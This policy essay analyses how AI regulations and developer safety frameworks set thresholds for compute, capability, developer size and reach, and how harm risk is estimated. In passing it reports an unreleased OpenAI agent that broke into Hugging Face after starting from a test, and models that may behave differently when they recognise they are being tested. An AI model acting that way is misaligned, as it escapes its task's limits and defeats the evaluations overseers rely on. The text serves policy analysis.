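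Two hypothetical models are each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. One is an office assistant with ordinary test scores and 40,000 business customers in the EU. The other is a coding agent with 300 customers and nearly the best scores of any model on tests of breaking into computer systems. Because the Act allows designation for capabilities *or* impact, the Commission could make a case for designating the assistant for its reach and the agent for its capabilities. It could also designate neither model, and the developers could not have predicted the outcome with much confidence when training began.

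The factors also overlap. A language model's training compute follows from its parameters and training data, so the three factors about how the developer built the model are largely one quantity counted three times. An official who added up the factors would give that quantity far too much weight. The mistake would be worst for a small model that an ingenious developer had made unusually capable. Such models are a main reason for having a power that applies below the line, but they would look harmless on all three factors, so the official has to judge them mostly by their evaluations.

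### The FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private organisations would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both, although the phrase suggests a fixed level of safety.

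If safeguards pass only when a model's expected benefits exceed its expected loss, the acceptable risk depends on the benefits. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $100 million. Its safeguards pass if the expected benefits are $1 billion but fail if they are $50 million. If another verifier puts the chance of disaster at one in 50, the expected loss is $2 billion and the safeguards fail in both cases. With so few past incidents, two competent verifiers could well disagree by that much.

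The bill doesn't define "benefits". Verifiers would have to decide whether a developer's profits count and how to weigh deaths against money, unless the government settled those questions in regulations.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. A very large developer would then hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on any weaknesses and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether it was enough.

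Supporters like the bill's flexibility. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model of verification, argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods.

Competition could also reward leniency, since the developer chooses the verifier. The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate mitigation. The exception is when the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would otherwise face little risk, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct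 that led to death or serious injury. For the separate annual audit, the bill forbids developers to make the auditor's pay depend on the findings, but it has no such clause for verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulation.

The consequences of failing are also unclear. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or failing to respond to a report. The bill sets no penalty for an adverse opinion itself, but it directs the Under Secretary to write provisions on when corrective action is mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom therefore wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

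The Secretary's power may be wider than that criticism assumes. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Read literally, these definitions cover a model that poses such a risk today, even if nobody expects the disaster soon. A court might well give more weight to the word "imminent". Congress should settle this before passing the bill, because the answer determines whether there is any enforceable step between a critical report and an emergency.

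If three companies were very large developers, the verifiers would produce at least six reports a year. At the invented costs above, a rule would become cheaper than a standard during the third year. By then the Under Secretary would also have real assessments to learn from, and the bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for them. Starting with a standard could therefore be a sensible way to gather evidence for a later rule.

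### Letting a number open the inquiry

A mixed approach uses a numerical line to decide which models get a closer look and stated factors to decide what happens to them. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a version that uses training compute as a first filter and capability tests to make up for its limitations. The FRONTIER Act has the same structure at its top tier. The bill assigns companies to tiers by compute, revenue and spending, and capability is considered when the risk is assessed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, instead describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do.

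By the earlier figures, if 20 of 100 models cross the line, a rule alone would cost roughly $15 million and a standard alone $41 million. Writing both, checking all 100 models against the number and fully reviewing the 20 would cost about $24 million. The real cost of this combined approach might be lower, because a number that only triggers a review needs less study than one that decides the outcome.

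The numerical threshold can also be set lower than it otherwise would be, because putting the developer of a harmless model through an unnecessary review is less serious than leaving a dangerous model unreviewed.

A bad rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, as the 100-to-1 ratio did in crack sentencing. A reviewer can count such mistakes fairly easily by looking for training runs that finish just under the line or incidents involving models below it. The mistakes of a standard are more scattered. Similar models get different results, as similar offenders did before the sentencing guidelines, and a reviewer has to compare the official's reasons case by case to notice. A standard may also produce no decisions, perhaps because no model needed one or because nobody was looking.

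In the mixed form, the inquiry into the stated factors can become a formality. If 50 models cross the line and all 50 get the same result, the factors may be having no effect on the decision. All 50 may also have deserved that result, so a reviewer would need to re-examine a few of them independently to find out.

The mixed form can also miss cases below the numerical threshold, because they are never reviewed. The EU can address this through Annex XIII, if the Commission uses it. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent power, and its Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI would not face the adequacy test, whatever its model could do. A dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations would be outside even the emergency powers until Congress changed the law.

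## Choosing what to measure

Lawmakers can base a numerical threshold on four main measures: the compute used to train a model, the model's results in capability tests, the size or spending of its developer, and its reach after release. They can compare these measures by asking whether the developer can know the figure before building the model, whether an outsider can check it, whether it rises and falls with the risk, and whether a company can stay below the threshold without making its model any safer.

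A measure can be precise without tracking what matters. A forensic laboratory can weigh a bag of crack to a fraction of a gram, but weight can be a poor guide to the seriousness of a crime, as the old drug tiers showed.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it track risk? | How could a company evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, from chips and running time | Roughly, and less well since 2024 | By moving work into stages that the law does not count |
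| Capability tests | No | Only with access to the model | Best of the four, for the dangers tested | By testing weakly or reading the results leniently |
| Developer size or spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Weakly | By splitting the company or delaying sales |
| Reach after release | No | Partly | Well for widespread failures, badly for weapons | By selling through others or using the model only in-house |

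### The 2024 argument over compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the best first filter then available. They relied on scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text. Models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities, and so can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they fail at a job that many people rely on.

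Compute also has practical advantages. A developer must plan it before a run, and the data centre's owner can check it without seeing the model's design, because the total depends on how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. An Nvidia A100, once a standard training chip, can do about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 would take some 53,000 of them ten weeks at full speed, and longer in practice because chips seldom sustain that speed. A company could hardly hide a project that large. Heim and Koessler also thought that evasion would mostly be self-defeating, since cutting training compute would normally produce a weaker and less dangerous model.

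They called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They wanted it used mainly to identify models that need further scrutiny. Crossing a compute threshold could trigger notification, testing and even some precautionary safeguards, as long as the developer could drop the safeguards if they proved unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in the same year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Cleaner data, better training methods and new designs can all improve a model without extra compute. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Risk also depends on factors that a count of operations leaves out, such as what the training data contained and where people use the model. Doctors use a simple threshold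 for low birth weight, but they have good evidence linking low birth weight to harm.

The comparison with BLOOM is weaker than it looks because it ranks models by parameters. Compute also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model may still have used a lot of it. Cohere also acknowledged that probably no existing model had reached the thresholds, so its examples likely all came from below them. Hooker's objections are strong against using compute to measure danger, but weaker against using it only to select models for testing, which is all that Heim and Koessler proposed. But this filter still fails if dangerous models fall below the threshold, and Cohere warned that models well below it might increasingly outperform those above it. Changes in training have since made that warning more serious.

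### What reasoning training and distillation changed

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took an estimated 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave that estimate in a 2025 article written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind. Developers then began adding reasoning training, in which they reward a model for working through hard problems to the right answer.

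A little extra compute after pre-training can greatly improve a model's scores, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, probably with less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH mathematics test. Epoch AI judged that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

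The compute figures are guesses because OpenAI has not published them. The o1 model also worked longer on each question, so the comparison combines the effects of both changes. Even so, a compute threshold can miss a large gain in capability. If a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10 per cent for reasoning, the total is 5.5 × 10^25, still little more than half the American threshold, although the model may have become far better at hard problems.

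Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. But they advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute. That reason no longer holds. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Drafters should now count the later stages, as the FRONTIER Act does. The total will still understate some models' capability, because an operation spent on reasoning training can add much more capability than one spent on pre-training.

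A training total also leaves out *inference-time computation*, the work a model does while answering. A user gets better results from the same model by paying for longer answers or by connecting it to a web browser or programming tools. The danger may come from a system that somebody builds around the model a year after training, which the developer's figure doesn't cover.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a large "teacher", causes a different difficulty. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student's own training run would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. DistilBERT was a small, early language model, and the student of a frontier model might lose more of the abilities that matter. But developers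 now distil routinely, and Epoch AI found that the rules typically count only the student's run.

A legislature could add the teacher's compute to the student's. Every distilled copy of a large model would then exceed the threshold, including the harmless ones, and a company that had distilled a rival's model might not know how much compute the teacher used. Legislatures must also decide whether to count the compute used when one model generates text to train another. Such text accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not.

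Compute and progress have also been less closely linked at the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of compute growth, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear first among the models with the most compute, so compute can serve as a filter. The California working group's report, by Arnold and Bernardo, also accepts compute as a first filter but not as the only measure.

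### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number for comparing models and pacing their development. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out the idea in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The developer takes N word fragments of such text and records the probability, p, that the model had given to each fragment that actually came next. Then

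log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower score is better. Pachocki's figure for GPT-3.5 is about 0.99. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 per cent. A recent model at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability between 0.68 and 0.70, close to 50 per cent. He wants developers to agree on a score that none will go below until they have reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

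Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, because it falls when engineers find a way to train a better model with the same number of operations. But it misses most of what developers do after pre-training. Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi read OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A legal limit based on perplexity would have treated them as near equals. Compute is better in this respect, because a regulator can at least add reasoning training to the total.

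Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model splits it into fragments. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it splits text the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set of internal code. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring prediction per byte of text instead, which would remove the effect of the splitting. Companies would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on, and a developer could improve its score by training on similar material.

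Some text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence near that floor. Evenly spaced tiers would therefore be a mistake. Perplexity is worth publishing as a warning sign within one company's series of models, where the test stays the same, but it is a poor basis for a legal duty.

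### What the capability thresholds say

Capability thresholds describe the danger directly, so their wording matters more. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, labeled CB-1 and CB-2 in the company's model reports.

A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed this threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment.

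CB-2 covers new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, could use the model to do work that would otherwise require "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number, and its baseline for comparison is a world where the best models available are those of 2023.

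The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* describes OpenAI's two cyber levels as they stood in January 2026. A model is at High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model is at Critical if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on previously unknown flaws) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also at Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August.

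These definitions describe the danger clearly but do not specify how to measure it. CB-1 depends on *uplift*, the increase in a person's success due to the model's help. If 10 per cent of biology students complete a laboratory task without the model and 15 per cent complete it with the model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a relative increase of 50 per cent. Either figure could count as "significant". OpenAI's terms "reasonably hardened" and "many" are similarly open to interpretation. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

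A company can move a capability threshold by rewording it. The earlier version of CB-2 covered models that assisted "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The May 2026 version requires the model to substitute for a leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but on a plain reading substitution is harder than assistance, so a model could have crossed the old threshold and still be below the new one. A change to a compute threshold would have been easier to notice because the number itself would be different.

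OpenAI's Astra model shows how slowly a test can produce an answer. In August 2026, with the model already trained, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and kept testing. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI was sensible to treat an inconclusive result as a provisional yes, and a regulator could require developers to do the same.

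A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 review that found some of the company's tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

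The developer usually runs these tests and pays for whatever measures the results require. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. A company expecting such costs has a reason to interpret a doubtful result in its own favour, and vague wording makes that easier.

### How specific the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much twelve AI developers had committed to in their safety frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment, and commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One of the four equally weighted groups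 of criteria covers how a company defines acceptable risk and the thresholds that follow from it.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
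| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A framework that combined the companies' best practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall but only 39 per cent on risk analysis. Copying one another would therefore improve companies' thresholds less than most other parts of their frameworks.

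The scores are for documents, so they are weak evidence of how safely a company behaves. A developer could score well by setting a clear threshold that is far too high. The researchers had to judge how fully each framework met each criterion, and SaferAI had helped write G42's. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. But the finding about vague thresholds fits the wording above, including that of the newer CB-1 and CB-2.

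A precise threshold gives outsiders little protection if the developer can delete it after a model crosses it. Stelling and colleagues also describe an example from xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which scored above the draft thresholds in cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

### Developer size and spending

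Some of these problems disappear if the law covers companies instead of models. Epoch AI suggests organisation-level rules as one way to avoid disputes over what counts as training compute. A company's total AI spending includes its teacher models, its reward models (which grade answers during reasoning training) and its failed experiments, which a compute count for a single model may leave out. Auditors can check this spending, and the company can forecast it. Many safety duties also belong to the company, which guards the model files, decides which staff may use an unreleased model, and handles reports from worried employees.

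Company-level rules would also cover a small model that a large company distilled in-house, but not one that a small outside firm distilled from the large company's model. The outside firm might have weaker safeguards.

California's working group advised against generic developer-level thresholds. Regulators can infer little about a particular model from the size of the firm. A large retailer may use only a harmless chatbot, while a laboratory with fifty staff may have a dangerous model. A threshold based on AI spending instead of total revenue would exclude the retailer but still miss the small laboratory.

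Requiring developers to meet two tests can create gaps. A "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act must have both spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it had built the most capable model in the world. Congress could close this gap by making very high spending enough on its own. Company size is still useful for deciding which companies can afford an audit.

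### Reach after release

The number of users is a good measure for some harms. If a model gives wrong medical advice in one answer in 10,000, the harm grows with the number of people who ask. A chatbot with 100 million users deserves more attention than one with 1,000, even if they run on the same model. Heim and Koessler suggested considering user numbers alongside compute for this reason, but noted that nobody can know them before release.

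The number of people who use a model can badly mislead a regulator about weapons risk, because one capable user may be enough to cause harm. It also misses danger inside the company. OpenAI had not released the model whose agent, starting from a test, broke into Hugging Face, so a count of customers would have been zero. Anthropic's policy treats models used within AI companies as the most likely near-term source of sabotage, since they could influence how their successors are trained.

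Counting users is difficult too. One business customer may offer a model to a million people through its own app. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it may never know how many people run it. Reach therefore works best as a second trigger for review, for models that fell below the compute threshold but later became widely used.

A drafter can also define the covered class by relative performance, for example as every model within a year of the leaders on a broad set of tests. This definition keeps up with the technology without new legislation. But a model could leave the class because others had improved, while remaining just as able to help with a weapon. Safeguards against a particular danger therefore need an absolute threshold, while a relative one suits duties that apply only at the frontier, such as reporting new abilities.

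### Combining a cheap filter with a costly test

No single measure meets all four criteria, which is another reason to use a numerical threshold to select models and then evaluate each of those more closely. If the threshold catches a share f of the dangerous models and the evaluation identifies a share t of those, the two steps together find a share f × t of all dangerous models.

Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. A filter flags 20 models for review, including 4 of the dangerous ones, and the test detects 90 per cent of those. On average, this finds 3.6 of the 5, and even a perfect test would find only 4. With a lower threshold that flags 40 models, including all 5, the same test finds 4.5. The 20 extra reviews cost $8 million at the $400,000 each assumed earlier. If each dangerous model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster that a review would prevent, finding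 0.9 more of them would save $9 million on average, so lowering the threshold would be only just worthwhile.

A regulator could run the scheme in this order:

1. Name the harm and work out how a model would contribute to it. Choose the costly test from that account, before choosing the filter.
2. Set the compute filter low, count all later training by the developer, and require a separate declaration of any teacher model and the text it supplied. Have developers give an estimate before the run and a final figure after it.
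3. Add another way in for models below the filter, based on quick capability tests or wide use. Test a few of the remaining models at random, since otherwise nobody will learn what the filter misses.
4. Fix the details of the costly test in advance: the passing score, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the time it gets for each. Give an outside tester enough access to repeat it.
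5. Allow three results, "below", "above" and "cannot rule out". Treat the last as "above" until better evidence arrives, and let the developer remove precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.
6. Test again after substantial further training or when a new tool makes the model much more capable.

The random tests in the third step also provide the best warning that the filter has stopped working, which is that models below the line score as well as those above it. Another warning is that models improve greatly while the proxy hardly changes, as happened with perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Regulators should look for runs that finish just under the threshold, and also for growing disputes over what counts as part of a run, because companies argue most about a definition when it decides their duties.

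The costly test can also stop being useful, because once nearly every new model gets full marks, it can no longer distinguish a modest improvement from a dangerous one. OpenAI says that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period. Repeated verdicts of "cannot rule out" are another sign that a test is becoming less useful. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it liked. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than that one, so that it would not depend on those judgements alone. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, although it had judged that the model did not cross the threshold.

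## Estimating risk from few cases

A capability test shows what a model can do under controlled conditions. To decide whether that ability justifies a legal duty, a regulator also needs to estimate how often it would lead to real harm and how severe that harm would be. AI regulators have nothing like the Sentencing Commission's 10,500 case files, so they have to rely on records with no harmful incidents, small trials and expert opinion, and their estimates still have wide ranges.

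### Sixty releases without serious harm

Suppose developers had released 60 powerful models and none had caused serious harm. The risk could still be substantial. If each release had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, there would be a 55 per cent chance that none of the 60 did.

A *95% upper bound* marks the point at which such a clean record becomes implausible. If the chance of harm per release is p, the chance of 60 clean releases is (1 − p)^60. Setting that equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

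p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If the risk per release were above the upper bound, an entirely clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of releases, so it falls slowly. Getting it down to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean releases.

To get a best guess rather than an upper bound, statisticians often use Bayes' rule. They combine a *prior*, their beliefs about the possible rates before seeing the data, with the data to get updated beliefs, called the *posterior*. The *posterior mean* is the average rate under those updated beliefs. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and after 60 clean releases it gives a posterior mean of 1/62, or 1.6 per cent. A Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 100 per cent, gives 0.5/61, or 0.8 per cent.

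Both priors work like imaginary data. The uniform prior adds two imaginary releases, one of them harmful, and the Jeffreys prior adds one that was half harmful. These additions would hardly matter with thousands of real releases, but with only 60, the uniform prior gives an estimate twice as high as the Jeffreys prior. The chance of at least one serious harm in the next 60 releases is 50 per cent under the uniform prior and 29 per cent under the Jeffreys prior.

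All these figures assume that the releases are independent and alike, but AI releases are neither. Models from one company share training data and safeguards, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on the others. Newer models can do things that older ones couldn't, so a long record of weak models causing no harm is poor evidence about a strong one.

| Assumption about the 60 clean releases | 95% upper bound |
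|---|---|
| 60 separate and similar releases | 4.9% per release |
| 12 families of 5 models, each family safe or harmful as a whole | 22% per family |
| Only the latest 5 models able to cause the harm | 45% per capable release |

Recent models have also had little time to cause harm, and investigators may not trace a harm back to the model that contributed to it, so the record may understate risk. But it may overstate the next model's risk if developers improve their safeguards with each release.

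### From capability to expected harm

Another approach is to break the route from a model to a disaster into steps and estimate each one, since there may be data on some steps even when there is none on the whole route. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try this for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They want a common minimum threshold for all companies, because the companies' own thresholds differ so much that outsiders cannot easily compare them.

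Their basic quantity is expected harm, the average harm per year. For one kind of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all kinds of attack.

In business email fraud, a criminal poses as someone such as a manager to obtain a payment. Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI there would be 2 million attempts a year, a 17 per cent success rate and a loss of $250,000 per success, which comes to $85 billion. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 300,000 attempts, of which 20 per cent would succeed. That makes 60,000 more frauds and another $15 billion in losses a year.

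For an attack with several steps, P is a product. To take over a company's network, an intruder has to get in (60 per cent), run malicious code (50), gain higher privileges (70), move to other machines (65), collect data (90), get the data out (85) and turn the access into damage or money (80). These are the paper's estimates of the chance of success at each step, given that the earlier steps worked, and they multiply to 8.4 per cent. A model's help can matter most at the least likely step. Raising the 50 per cent step to certainty would double the overall chance, while doing the same for the 90 per cent step would increase it by only a ninth.

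For the final total, however, the paper sets P at 60 per cent, because Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attacks on a practice network. That is about seven times the product, 8.4 per cent. Anterola and colleagues point out the mismatch but do not resolve it. Using 8.4 per cent would reduce the estimated harm from AI-assisted attacks on large companies' networks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion a year.

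The estimated harm from ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model. Nearly three-quarters comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The calculation leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders, who are probably best prepared for those crimes. If defenders prevented 75 per cent of the harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

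The estimate depends heavily on who can use the model. It doubles to $135.8 billion if anyone can download the model, but falls to $320 million if only vetted customers can use it and to under $10 million if it stays in-house. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release allows. The $1 billion figure comes from the California act, which applies it to a single incident, whereas this estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

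### The proposed cyber minimum

These dollar estimates cannot show where the threshold should go. By the paper's own figures, public access to a model that never completed the practice attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times the benchmark. Raising the completion rate from zero to six in ten increases the estimate by only 36 per cent. Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed minimum does not depend on the dollar figures.

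The minimum uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts in advance and give the model 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) for each attempt.

| Model | Released | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
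|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

*Exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end.*

The paper lists the success rate of both Opus models as below 5 per cent, but there were too few attempts to establish that. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 completed only 16 of the 32 steps on average, which is better evidence of a low success rate because it means the model was usually far from finishing.

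Under the proposed rule, a model crosses the threshold when the lower end of its interval is above zero. A single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run can decide the result, which the rule was meant to prevent. The chance of crossing therefore rises with the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would cross the threshold in 40 per cent of ten-attempt tests and 95 per cent of sixty-attempt tests. A regulator could instead require the lower end to be above 5 per cent, which would take three successes in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because nobody has to defend a particular percentage.

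Models did better with larger token budgets, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. A fixed budget makes results comparable but may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

The proposed shared minimum would still have made a difference in April 2026 by requiring both OpenAI and Anthropic to act. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the practice network but crossed no cyber threshold, because the company's policy had none.

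### The missing estimates for biology

Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to correct some of their guesses using later data. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is close to zero, P has no observed value for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical.

Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The available tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, where models already do well. On one virology test, the best models score about 52 per cent and experts about 22 per cent. The harder barriers, such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent, are physical or depend on practical skill. Nobody has published agreed estimates of how much AI helps at those stages, and without them the calculation cannot produce a threshold.

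Even if a model makes success at the planning stage almost certain, the overall chance of a successful attack can remain low because the other stages still limit it. But multiplying one probability per stage can understate the risk if an attacker has several ways through a stage. Two independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 19 per cent chance that at least one works. Laboratory automation may also weaken the physical barriers over time.

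The paper describes what a biological threshold might look like once the estimates exist. Experts would estimate a range for AI's effect at each stage, and a computer would run many simulations across those ranges. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results showed, for example, a doubling of the chance of success, with the increase concentrated in the physical and practical stages. A one-in-ten chance of a doubling would therefore be enough.

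The doubling comes from Anthropic's trials, which measured how much better people's written plans scored with a model's help. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, which was just under the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without uncertainty intervals, so the true ratio for Opus 4.5 could easily be 2 or more. A higher score on a written plan also doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of carrying it out.

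### A threshold for the pace of AI research

For models that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead of estimating harm, because the situation has no precedent. A model would cross it by making progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

They derived this from the companies' wording. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is double the usual rate, measured over a year. Three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double speed produces 24, so each is 12 months more than normal.

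The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmark scores into one. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the trend.

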